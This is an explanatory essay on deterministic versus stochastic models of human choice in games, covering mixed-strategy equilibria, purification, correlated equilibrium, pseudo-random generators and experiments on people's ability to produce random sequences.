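# Should human behaviour in games be modelled as deterministic or stochastic?

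## What is the difference between a deterministic and a stochastic model of a choice?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use it to analyse auctions, wage bargaining and poker, among other things. They also run experiments in which volunteers play simple games for small sums of money, and try to predict what the volunteers will do. A deterministic model of a player predicts the single choice the player will make, while a stochastic, or probabilistic, model assigns a probability to every choice the player could make. Researchers disagree over which kind suits human behaviour, but some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people switch between several meanings of "deterministic".

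### Games, payoffs and strategies

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and in experiments it usually stands for money. A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation the game can produce. A pure strategy involves no chance ("always show heads"), while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy ("toss the coin and show whatever comes up").

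Two games serve as examples throughout. In matching pennies, each of two players secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar to player 2 if they differ. Each cell of the table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

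Rock-paper-scissors has three actions. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and two identical gestures make a draw.

| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Player 1: paper** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: scissors** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In these games, one player wins whatever the other loses, so a player who can guess the opponent's next move profits from it. Both players therefore have a strong incentive to be unpredictable, which makes the games a hard test for a predictive model. The only equilibrium in both games (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) is mixed, with each player choosing every action with equal probability.

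### The two models as functions

Tagiew (2012), in *Mining Determinism in Human Strategic Behavior*, writes a deterministic model as a function that takes a game and a history and returns a decision. In slightly plainer notation:

f(game, history) = choice

The history is whatever the model takes into account from earlier rounds. One rule that Tagiew's software extracted from recorded rounds of rock-paper-scissors is that paper follows rock, scissors follow paper, and rock follows scissors. If the history ends in rock, this rule always returns paper.

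A stochastic model has the same inputs and a different kind of output:

p(choice | game, history)

The vertical bar means "given". For each game and history, the function assigns each available choice a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. After rock, such a model might give paper 0.5, scissors 0.3 and rock 0.2. Tagiew's rule also fits this format, with paper at 1 and the other two at 0. Any deterministic model f becomes a stochastic model if p equals 1 for the choice that f returns and 0 for the rest, so deterministic models are a special case of stochastic models.

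A single choice of scissors after rock refutes the deterministic rule if it is read strictly, but only a long record can count against the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example one in which paper followed 40 of 200 rocks. In practice hardly anyone reads deterministic rules so strictly. Researchers report the percentage of moves that the rule predicts correctly, and even if they don't call it that, they have a stochastic model once they attach that percentage to the next forecast.

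Decision theorists make the same distinction for a person choosing alone. In slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory*, Im (2024) defines a choice function as a mapping from each menu of alternatives to one item on that menu. The stochastic counterpart assigns a probability to each item on the menu.

A stochastic model of a choice assigns a probability to each possible move, and those probabilities can depend on the history of play. Rutledge-Taylor and West (2004), in *Cognitive modeling versus game theory*, raised the possibility that human play, across time and across individuals, amounts to moves made at random with certain probabilities. Tagiew quotes the passage as a statement of the non-deterministic view, but Rutledge-Taylor and West were testing this hypothesis, and it failed. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock counts double, no fixed set of move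 probabilities could account for the scores. This result counts against a model of the form p(choice | game), which leaves out the preceding moves, but not against a stochastic model that includes them.

A player's strategy is also different from the model an observer uses to predict the player's choice, so one can be deterministic while the other is stochastic. For example, a player may follow a pure strategy, but an observer who doesn't know which one can at best assign probabilities to the player's choices.

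### Causes, rules and forecasts

Whether human behaviour is deterministic can be a question about physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if its state at one time and the laws of nature allow only one future. It adds that for human beings and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all". Chaotic systems follow exact laws but are hard to predict, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Parts of a world that is not deterministic could also be highly predictable.

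In an example from the same article, Mary looks up one night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a bit longer. The star's light entered the solar system only about a day before, so determining her decision a month ahead would require the state of everything within a light-month of her. Tagiew's model of rock-paper-scissors takes six inputs, the last three gestures of each player. Even if physics determines everything that Mary and the players do, that doesn't guarantee that six gestures are enough to determine the next one.

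Whether the inputs an observer records determine the choice is a separate question, and it can be tested. If the same recorded inputs occur twice and different choices follow, no deterministic rule over those inputs can be right. The question is meaningful only for a stated list of inputs, because one can always add an input that distinguishes the two occasions. If the history includes the date and the round number, for example, no situation ever repeats, so some deterministic rule fits any record.

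Tagiew and Ignatov (2014) ran into this limit in *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games*. They reanalysed an experiment in which one player could give £1.60 to each of two others, the followers. Each follower could then give back nothing, £1, £2 or £3, at a cost of half the amount given. In one version, the second follower decided after seeing both of the first player's decisions and the first follower's gift. Tagiew and Ignatov's only assumption about behaviour was that it is deterministic. For every combination of those three inputs, at least half of the second followers' decisions were to give nothing. The best deterministic rule based on the inputs is therefore to predict "nothing" every time, which was right for 71.2% of 448 decisions. Tagiew and Ignatov concede that hidden variables might well explain the rest, but nobody can build a useful model from unobserved variables.

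The visible inputs did have some predictive value, because second followers gave something more often when the first follower had given more than £1. A stochastic model can represent this by raising the probability of a gift in those cases, but a deterministic model still predicts "nothing" as long as that probability is below one half.

Which model forecasts best with the available data is a separate question, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) criticises most earlier research for picking the parameters that best explained choices already on record. It instead tunes each model on one set of choices and scores it on another. The difference between fitting and forecasting is large when there are many possible histories and few observations. Six gestures with three possibilities each make 3⁶ = 729 histories,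 and Tagiew had 540 usable decisions from ten students, so at least 189 histories never came up. Even if a perfect rule existed for all 729, the data could not reveal it without some assumption about which histories resemble each other.

Tagiew holds that a stochastic view of players is "too shallow" for someone who merely watches, since deterministic models give much more exact predictions. He would use probabilities only where clearing up the uncertainty is impossible or too costly. This has some merit as advice on what to look for, because a researcher who attributes every unexplained move to chance will stop looking for the explanation. As a rule for forecasting, it would still allow probabilities in most cases, because experimenters typically record moves and payoffs but very little about the player's state of mind.

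### Hidden inputs and pseudo-random players

Suppose a manager chooses between two actions, A and B, and always picks A after eating eggs for breakfast and B after anything else. The manager eats eggs on 60% of mornings, in no particular order. An observer who sees the breakfast can predict every choice, but a rival firm that sees only the choices can do no better than give A a probability of 0.6. The breakfast detail comes from *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), lecture notes that consider how a choice might depend on factors outside the model; the numbers here are only for illustration.

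Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if the price of eggs rises, the manager may choose A less often for reasons that have nothing to do with the game. The rival's forecast of 0.6 was good only while the manager's diet stayed the same. More generally, a stochastic model that stands in for a hidden input remains accurate only as long as the distribution of that input doesn't change.

Behaviour can look random even when no input is hidden. Rutledge-Taylor and West describe earlier simulations in which two very simple neural networks played rock-paper-scissors against each other. Each network's only inputs were its opponent's recent moves, and it added 1 to or subtracted 1 from its connection weights depending on the result. The networks' interaction produced chaos-like behaviour that resembled random play.

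Engineers produce the same effect on purpose. A pseudo-random number generator, by the definition in NIST's *pseudorandom number generator*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, is a deterministic process that starts from an input called a seed and puts out values that appear random under specified statistical tests. One of the simplest kinds, the linear congruential generator, computes each number from the one before:

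xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Take a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and the seed 7. The sequence runs 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then starts over. A player of matching pennies who shows heads for 8 or more and tails otherwise would play T T T H H H T H H H H T T T H T, with eight of each. An opponent who knows the formula and the seed wins every round. To anyone else it looks much like coin tossing. (The player should not use odd and even numbers instead, since these alternate strictly.)

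Generators of this type much larger than the sixteen-number example can also be learned. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on many such sequences. With m held fixed, at values up to 2³² (about four billion), the networks learned to continue sequences whose a and c were not in the training data. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied a widely used family of generators that scramble each number before outputting it. Their networks could predict the output even when it was a single bit, which is all that a heads-or-tails player reveals in a round. The number of earlier outputs a network needed grew roughly with the square root of m.

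A probability of one half for heads is thus a sensible forecast for one observer of such a player and a poor one for another who watches the same sequence. If the player uses a generator built for cryptography, the only difference between the observers should be whether they know the seed, because NIST's definition requires that nobody without the seed can predict the output. The probabilities in a stochastic model describe both the player and the observer's knowledge, so a forecast of one half is not evidence that the player chose at random.

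### One random person or many predictable ones

Totals over a group of people can hide whether each person randomises. One group of 100 might contain 60 people who always choose A and 40 who always choose B, while in another group of 100, each person chooses A with probability 0.6 on every occasion. Someone who meets one person at random from either group should expect A with probability 0.6. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats the two cases as equivalent for this reason. In matching pennies, the stable half-and-half pattern may come from players who all randomise, or from a population in which half always show heads and half always show tails.

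More people will not separate the two cases if each of them chooses once. A second choice from the same people will, provided that the researcher keeps track of who chose what. These are the expected numbers after two choices each:

| | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always choose A, 40 always choose B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| All 100 choose A with probability 0.6 | 36 | 16 | 48 |

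The groups still have the same totals, 120 choices of A and 80 of B, but they differ in the last column. After ten rounds the difference is even larger, since fewer than one randomiser in a hundred would have made the same choice all ten times.

Real groups probably lie somewhere in between. Let each person have their own fixed probability of choosing A, and write μ for the average of these probabilities and σ² for their variance, a measure of how much people differ. If a person's two choices are independent, the expected share of people who switch is

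2 × (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)

If everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, σ² is 0 and 2 × 0.24 = 48% of people would switch. If everyone's probability is either 0 or 1, σ² reaches its maximum of 0.24 and nobody would switch. If half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, and 30% would switch.

According to the publisher's description of Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices in repeated trials, whether the trials are minutes or days apart. But a reversal rules out only the simplest deterministic model, in which each person has one favourite and always chooses it. A person who strictly alternates between A and B reverses every time, yet each choice is perfectly predictable from the last. Someone who learns from the first round may also have a good reason to change in the second.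 Distinguishing these people from randomisers requires longer records that preserve the order of the choices.

The difference between the models doesn't affect a one-off forecast about a stranger, but it matters a great deal when predicting the same person's second choice. After a member of the first group chooses A once, the probability that they will choose A again is 1, while for a member of the second group it is still 0.6.

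### Watching and playing

All of the forecasts so far are spectator predictions, in which someone outside the game forecasts a player's choices. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants watched part of one match in a game that was new to them and predicted the players' moves. The researchers pooled these predictions into a distribution and measured how much probability it gave to the moves the players actually made. By this measure, the pooled predictions did about as well as the researchers' own computer model of how people approach an unfamiliar game. Pooling brings back the difficulty about populations, because 60% of participants naming a move does not mean that any one of them was 60% sure of it.

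Unlike a spectator, a predictor who also plays affects the behaviour being predicted, because the opponent responds to the predictor's moves. Tagiew gives the example of a program that throws paper in every round of rock-paper-scissors. A human opponent soon answers with scissors every time, so the program could predict the opponent perfectly but would lose every round. If the program used its predictions to win, the opponent would have a reason to change, and the record behind those predictions would become outdated. Tagiew therefore restricts his models to prediction by spectators, so the accuracy he reports is for people playing each other.

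## Why do some games call for random play, and must anyone randomise?

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because one of the two players wants to switch in every cell of the table. If both show heads, player 2 loses and would rather show tails. Once player 2 shows tails, player 1 would rather show tails too, which gives player 2 a reason to go back to heads, and player 1 then wants to follow. The only equilibrium is the mixed one, but several prominent theorists have argued that no real player has to randomise to play it.

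### The case for being unpredictable

The oldest argument for random play is that it limits how badly a player can do on average. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p, and player 2 finds out what p is, but not how any particular toss will land. Player 1's expected payoff, the average over the possible results, is 2p − 1 dollars if player 2 shows heads and 1 − 2p if player 2 shows tails. Player 2 will pick the side that gives player 1 less. With p = 0.7 that is tails, and player 1 loses 40 cents a round on average. Only p = 1/2 makes both payoffs zero, so only an even mix protects player 1 from an expected loss against an opponent who knows p.

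Von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* that something similar holds in every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. As Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* puts it, the maximum of one player's minimum expected gain equals the minimum of the other's maximum expected loss, and each player has a mixed strategy that achieves this value. In matching pennies, the value is zero.

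The even mix is safe, but on average it earns zero against everybody, including people who play badly. If player 2 shows heads 60% of the time, player 1 could average 20 cents a round by always showing heads. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia observe in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that it is easy to avoid losing this game but hard to take every opportunity to win. Always showing heads also makes player 1 predictable, and player 2 may notice.

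Von Neumann's theorem covers only games of pure conflict. John Nash later proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. Pure strategies are isolated points, and best responses can cycle among them forever, as they do in matching pennies. The proof in Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes uses mixed strategies to fill the space between these points, and expected payoffs change smoothly across it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of strategies in which each player is giving a best response to the others.

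### A lopsided example

These equilibria have an odd feature that is hard to see in matching pennies because the game is so symmetrical. In the next game, the row player chooses top or bottom, the column player chooses left or right, and each cell lists the row player's points first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Here too, somebody wants to switch in every cell, so any equilibrium must be mixed. Let q be the probability of left. The row player will mix only if top and bottom have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the better one would be the only sensible choice:

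320q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q)

This gives 320q = 40, so q = 1/8. Now let p be the probability of top. The column player will mix only if left and right are equally good:

40p + 80(1 − p) = 80p + 40(1 − p)

This gives p = 1/2. In equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time and the column player chooses left one time in eight. Their expected payoffs are 75 and 60 points, respectively.

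The 320 doesn't appear in the second equation. If it were 80, the row player would still mix half and half, and only the column player would behave differently, choosing left half the time. Each player's proportions depend on the other player's payoffs. Most people wouldn't guess this, and in experiments people tend to favour the action with the large prize.

The safety argument also no longer supports the equilibrium in this game. A row player who chooses top one time in eight expects 75 points whatever the column player does. A row player who chooses top half the time, as in the equilibrium, also expects 75 if the column player goes left one time in eight, but only 60 if the column player always goes right. A cautious row player would therefore prefer the first mix, which is not part of the equilibrium.

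### Why would an indifferent player mix?

The derivation makes each player indifferent between the available actions, which leaves neither with a reason to randomise. If the column player chooses left one time in eight, the row player expects 75 points from top, bottom or any mixture of them. Osborne shows that in matching pennies, a player facing an opponent who mixes evenly has a one-half chance of winning whatever they do, so always showing heads works as well as tossing a coin and is simpler.

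So the row player has no reason of their own to choose top exactly half the time. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, writes that a player must randomise in equilibrium only to keep others from deviating, and "for himself, randomizing is unnecessary". It is hard to see how keeping others from deviating could motivate anyone to randomise in a single round, because the column player sees only the row player's move, not the probabilities behind it, and sees it too late to react.

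The problem depends on the assumption that players care only about expected payoffs. Someone who enjoys tossing coins has a reason to randomise, but that enjoyment gives them no reason to do so in the proportions that make the opponent indifferent.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" often causes confusion because it does not match how theorists apply the concept. Mixed strategies are a good example, because at least four accounts of them are in use, and they imply different things about how a player chooses.

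### Tossing an actual coin

On the literal account, a player decides to use a random device and follows the result. This does happen. Osborne and Rubinstein mention poker players who bluff at random, governments that audit random taxpayers and shops that offer random discounts. But they doubt that the equilibrium captures these players' motives. A tax authority, for example, wants taxpayers to know its audit policy and is not indifferent between audit rates.

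The lopsided game shows how much that matters. Suppose the row player could publish a binding promise to choose top 49% of the time. The column player would then choose left, which pays slightly more than right (60.4 points against 59.6), and the row player would expect about 177 points instead of 75. A player who can announce a binding mix strongly prefers some mixes to others, so the indifference that defines the equilibrium no longer holds.

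Osborne and Rubinstein's other example is a children's version of matching pennies played with fingers. They think a child playing it acts on a guess about the other player, or tries to mislead that player, rather than choosing at random. Aumann also finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

One reason to randomise deliberately is that an opponent might discover a player's plans. If there is a 1% chance that the opponent in matching pennies learns a player's probabilities, any uneven mix loses money on average in that 1% of cases and gains nothing in the rest, so tossing a fair coin becomes strictly best. Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* develops this idea for two-player games generally. Its players differ in how likely they think the opponent is to discover their mix. Apart from exceptional cases, an equilibrium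 of the original game can be approximated by one in which almost every such player's choice is strictly best. This explains why a player would toss a coin when leaks are a real danger, but the account still combines that reason with players' uncertainty about each other.

### Harsanyi's private payoffs

*Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973) shows that the same proportions can arise without anyone randomising if no player knows exactly what an outcome is worth to another. The result is called purification because it replaces mixed strategies with pure ones.

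In the lopsided game, suppose the row player gets a small bonus for choosing top, equally likely to be anything between −10 and +10 points (a negative bonus is a penalty). The column player gets the same kind of bonus for choosing left. The two bonuses are independent, and each player knows their own but only the range of the other's. Again, p and q are the probabilities of top and left, this time to somebody who can't see the bonuses.

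The row player does best to choose top whenever the bonus is above 40 − 320q, and the column player does best to choose left whenever the bonus is above 80p − 40. The chance that a bonus exceeds some cut-off c is (10 − c)/20, which gives two equations:

p = (10 − (40 − 320q)) / 20 = 16q − 1.5

q = (10 − (80p − 40)) / 20 = 2.5 − 4p

The solution is p ≈ 0.592 and q ≈ 0.131. The row player chooses top if the bonus is above about −1.8, and the column player chooses left if the bonus is above about 7.4. Both follow a fixed rule, and except in the freak case where a bonus falls exactly on the cut-off, both have one best action and take it. The same calculation with smaller bonuses gives proportions closer to those of the mixed equilibrium:

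| Range of bonuses | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to +10 | 59.2% | 13.1% |
| −1 to +1 | 50.9% | 12.5% |
| −0.1 to +0.1 | 50.1% | 12.5% |
| No bonuses (mixed equilibrium) | 50% | 12.5% |

Harsanyi proved that, in all but a few peculiar games, a private bonus to each player's payoffs can take the place of deliberate randomising. Aumann's summary is that "nobody really randomizes". A model that takes the bonuses as inputs would predict every move, but to an opponent who can't see them, the moves look like flips of a biased coin.

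Osborne and Rubinstein have several objections to explanations of this type, in which a player's action depends on private information. One is that people usually give reasons for their choices, so it's hard to believe that their deliberate behaviour depends on things they regard as irrelevant. This counts more against explanations based on moods or breakfasts than against Harsanyi's, because his small bonuses do give players a reason to choose one action over another.

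Their point about fragility does apply to him. Suppose the column players' bonuses all rise by one point and nobody has adjusted yet. The share choosing left rises from 13% to 18%. Before counting the row player's own bonus, top is then worth almost 18 points more than bottom. No penalty exceeds 10 points, so every row player should choose top. A change far too small for an outsider to notice has turned what looked like an even mixture into a certain choice of top, at least until the column players respond.

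They also ask anyone who explains a mixed equilibrium this way to name the outside factors and show that these factors vary enough to produce the required proportions. In their view, people who apply the concept rarely do this.

### Probabilities in the opponent's mind

Aumann goes further and drops the bonuses. In matching pennies, each player knows what they will do but gives probability one half to each of the other's moves. The mixture attributed to player 1 then describes player 2's uncertainty about player 1's move.

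In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) prove a theorem for two players that explains why each player's uncertainty about the other's action should exactly match the equilibrium probabilities. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities they assign to the other's actions. If each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational (maximises expected payoff given their beliefs), then the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

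The lopsided game shows why. Suppose the row player believes the column player will choose left with probability 1/4. Top is then worth 110 points and bottom 70, so a rational row player chooses top. The column player knows all this, so expects top for certain and chooses right. But the row player knows that too, so can't believe left has a probability of 1/4. The only conjectures consistent with this reasoning are probabilities of 1/8 for left and 1/2 for top.

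With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players' probabilities may differ only because their information differs, and the conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Aumann called mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" on this reading, because players must act as if they always knew what the others believed about them. He and Brandenburger later gave an example of such knowledge, in which a customer buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her. They added that they didn't want to make too much of the story.

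His alternative is correlated equilibrium. Imagine that chance picks a cell of the table and privately tells each player only their own part in it. If nobody gains by disobeying, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. His example is the game of chicken, in which two players can each give way or hold firm:

| | Give way | Hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Hold firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

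In the mixed equilibrium, each player gives way with probability 2/3, both hold firm one time in nine, and each player's expected payoff is 4⅔. In the correlated equilibrium, chance picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way. Each player still gives way with probability 2/3, but they never both hold firm, and the expected payoff rises to 5. An observer who forecast these players separately would get each one's frequencies right but wrongly predict that both would hold firm in a ninth of the rounds. A stochastic model of a game may therefore need probabilities for combinations of moves, even when no player randomises.

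The belief account's main weakness is that it predicts little. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it implies only that each player chooses some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies every action is a best response, so the account rules nothing out. Even a player who shows heads in every game is consistent with it, as long as opponents still believe the probability of heads is one half. This weakness matters much less on Rubinstein's view of game theory, which he treats as a study of the concepts people use in social reasoning rather than an attempt to predict behaviour. It is serious for a forecaster, because the probabilities in a conjecture match the frequencies in the data only if the conjecture is accurate.

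### Proportions in a population

Nash suggested reading a mixed strategy as the average play of a population whose members are matched at random and each use a pure strategy. In the lopsided game, half of the row players would always choose top, and one in eight column players would always choose left. This account does predict frequencies, and it doesn't require players to randomise or depend on knowing anyone's beliefs.

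This reading needs something to keep the proportions in place, since each member of the population is as indifferent as before. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that the reading could suit animals or even flowers, but that one has to specify the evolutionary forces that rule out other steady states. These forces don't always favour the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with a small reward for both players whenever they draw, the only equilibrium is still to play each move one third of the time. If a few mutants who always play rock enter a population that mixes evenly, they do as well as anyone else against ordinary members. Against each other they always draw and collect the reward, so they do better overall and spread.

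*Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, a 2011 CESifo working paper, proves that some equilibria have no counterpart when the population is finite. In games with two players and two actions each, a mixed equilibrium has a counterpart exactly when it is neutrally stable, which roughly means that no mutant can do better than the existing members of the population.

### What an opponent must be unable to predict

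Only the literal account includes a random process inside the player. In Harsanyi's account the player follows a fixed rule with a private input, in Aumann's the player knows what they will do, and in Nash's each person always does the same thing. All of these can produce the same table of probabilities. A mixed equilibrium therefore limits how well someone with the opponent's information can predict a move, but does not determine how the player chose it. A spectator with more information, such as the observer who saw the manager's breakfast, may still predict the move exactly.

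The limit on prediction is not always tight. In the lopsided game, someone who predicts "right" in every round will be correct seven times out of eight if the players are in equilibrium. Mixed play is hardest to predict when the probabilities are equal, as in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

When the same two people play again and again, correct proportions are no longer enough. A player who alternates strictly between heads and tails shows each half the time and loses every round to anyone who notices. What safety requires in repeated matching pennies is that

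p(heads | everything the opponent has seen so far) = 1/2

in every round and after every possible history. The next move must be independent of the observed history, though it may depend on things the opponent can't see. A pseudo-random generator with a secret seed will do if the opponent can't work out the pattern.

Repeated play against the same opponent is a bigger problem for some of these accounts than for others. A member of Nash's population who always shows heads is safe among strangers, but an opponent who meets them a second time can exploit the habit. Harsanyi's players need new bonuses in every round, independent of earlier ones. Otherwise, a column player with a permanent bonus of 9 would go left every time, and the row player would soon collect 320 points a round.

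A spectator who records only the moves has the same information about a player as the opponent does. If both players of matching pennies meet the condition, no rule based on past moves can predict the next move correctly more than half the time in the long run, whether the rule names one move or gives probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors the limit is one third. If a rule keeps beating these figures on new rounds, the moves contain a pattern that an opponent could have exploited too.

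## Why do people fail to produce random sequences?

A safe player of repeated matching pennies needs a sequence of moves with no pattern in it, and psychologists have found since the 1950s that people are bad at making one. In a typical experiment, volunteers try to imitate a tossed coin by calling out, writing down or typing a few hundred results. A good imitation, like safe play, must have the right frequencies (half heads and half tails), and each item must be independent of the ones before it. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) summarises earlier findings that people get the frequencies right when there are only two or three options, but fail at independence however many there are.

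### Testing a short sequence

This invented sequence of 20 tosses has the usual human fault in exaggerated form:

H T H H T H T T H T H H T H T T H T H T

The sequence contains ten heads and ten tails, so it passes a test of frequencies. But its alternation rate, the share of neighbouring pairs that differ, is too high at 79% (15 of 19). A fair coin averages 50% and gives 15 or more switches only about one time in a hundred.

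Pair frequencies show the same pattern in more detail. HT occurs eight times, TH seven times, and HH and TT only twice each, while a fair coin would average 4.75 of each. No run (an unbroken string of the same item) in this sequence is longer than two, while a fair coin produces a run of at least four in 77% of 20-toss sequences.

Lempel–Ziv complexity comes from a method of compressing files. In one version, one reads from left to right and cuts the sequence into phrases, each of them the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier:

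H | T | HH | THT | THTH | HTHTTHTHT

The last phrase is long because its first eight tosses repeat a stretch that began at the fourth toss. More phrases mean fewer repeated patterns. Strict alternation would give only three phrases, since everything from the third toss on is a copy of earlier tosses. But the measure is of little use for short sequences. The 16 pseudo-random moves of the small generator described earlier make five phrases, and the first 16 tosses here make five and part of a sixth, so the count does not reveal the excessive switching.

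A sequence can pass one of these tests and fail another badly. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) gives the example of someone who recites the alphabet over and over. Each letter has exactly the right frequency, but the pairs are far from random, because B always follows A.

As Neuringer (1986) explains in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random or that it isn't. However many tests a sequence passes, there may be another that it would fail. A failed test doesn't prove that the source wasn't a fair coin, because a coin can produce any sequence, and the one above is exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of 20 tosses. But a test can show that a certain kind of pattern is much more common in people's sequences than in a coin's.

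### The laboratory record

Wagenaar reviewed fifteen experiments in which volunteers chose among 2 to 26 options and produced sequences of 20 to 2,520 items. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, most often too much switching. The exception was a 1955 experiment in which people stamped an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored volunteers kept using the stamp already in their hand, and that this happened to cancel out the usual excess of switching.

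He was not impressed by the evidence as a whole. Any two experiments differed in more than one respect, so when their results conflicted (for example, on whether people do worse when they have to work faster), nobody could say why.

A much larger study leaves little doubt about the main finding. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, had 830 adults choose a digit from 1 to 9 every second and a half, 200 times in all. The instructions explained equal probabilities, independence and the absence of patterns, and the 30 people with the most random sequences won a bonus of €5. (The researchers excluded one participant who reported using a ten-sided die.)

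Angelike and Musch then tested how well each of about fifty measures could tell these sequences from digits based on atmospheric noise. The best measure, how often a digit recurs exactly three places later, was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The median gap between two appearances of the same digit was right 94% of the time, and Lempel–Ziv complexity only 73%, even with 200 digits. People who had studied probability at school tended to produce more random sequences than others, but theirs were still much less random than the noise.

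### Can people learn it?

Many early researchers concluded that people cannot behave randomly. Neuringer objected that nobody had tried to teach them to. People who had only heard violin music on the radio would all fail to play a concerto if handed a violin, but this would tell us very little about whether they could learn.

To begin with, seven of his students each typed 6,000 digits, all ones or twos, as randomly as they could, in 60 trials of 100. Every student failed at least two of five statistical tests. They then got feedback after each trial, in a table comparing their scores so far with those of a computer's random number generator. The students had to match the generator's whole spread of scores. A fair coin sometimes switches between heads and tails 40 times in 100 tosses and sometimes 58, so a student who always produced about 50 switches would have failed.

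After an average of less than six hours of training, all seven could complete 60 trials that the five tests could not distinguish from the computer's. In a second experiment, four high-school students did the same with ten tests. They needed an extra round of training because at first many of their trials had scores outside the computer's range, which the original statistical comparison missed.

Neuringer used eight tests on which the high-school students had never had feedback to check whether they had learned to be random or only to pass ten tests. Two students passed all eight and the other two passed six. But when he joined each student's last 60 trials into one sequence of 6,000 responses, all four failed the tests on blocks of four or five responses and the tests comparing each response with the one four or five places earlier. When the seven students in the first experiment later worked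 without feedback, two still passed every test, and the average number of failed tests was one, compared with four before training.

The training clearly taught something more general than the tests. It also left a pattern that could be found only in a record much longer than the 100 responses the students were learning to control. Eleven people is a small sample, but it is enough to show whether people can learn this at all.

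### Playing against somebody

Players of matching pennies have a reason to be random without being told, because their opponents can exploit patterns. In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu compared people playing this game with people instructed to produce a random sequence. As Yuan and Tessler recount in *Generating Random Sequences For You*, the players' sequences were more random, which is surprising if people fail mainly because they lack the ability.

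Unlike people instructed to produce random sequences, players want to win, find out after every round whether a habit has hurt their results, and have to think about their opponent's moves as well as their own. Thinking about the opponent could by itself make their choices more random, because people who are busy watching someone else may lose track of what they have just done.

Wong and colleagues tested the effect by having volunteers try to make a random sequence of 200 rock-paper-scissors moves, play 200 rounds against a computer that exploited patterns in their choices, and then try to make another random sequence. During the game, the Lempel–Ziv complexity of their moves was statistically indistinguishable from that of a computer's pseudo-random sequences. Telling some players that the computer was looking for patterns, and that they had to be as random as possible to win, made no further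 difference. The improvement disappeared after the game, so these players, unlike Neuringer's students, had not learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

The comparison with a computer probably overstates how random the players are. Angelike and Musch found Lempel–Ziv complexity to be one of the weaker measures for detecting human-generated sequences, although their task used nine digits and this task used three moves. A player could match a pseudo-random generator on this measure and still have habits that another test would detect.

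People may produce more complex sequences against a human opponent than against a computer. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, had nine people play rock-paper-scissors in every possible pairing. Each of the 36 pairs played three matches of 300 rounds, which gave 216 sequences. When people played a computer that moved at random, no sequence had a Lempel–Ziv count above 84. Against other people, 14 sequences had a count of exactly 84 and six had higher counts, with a maximum of 86.

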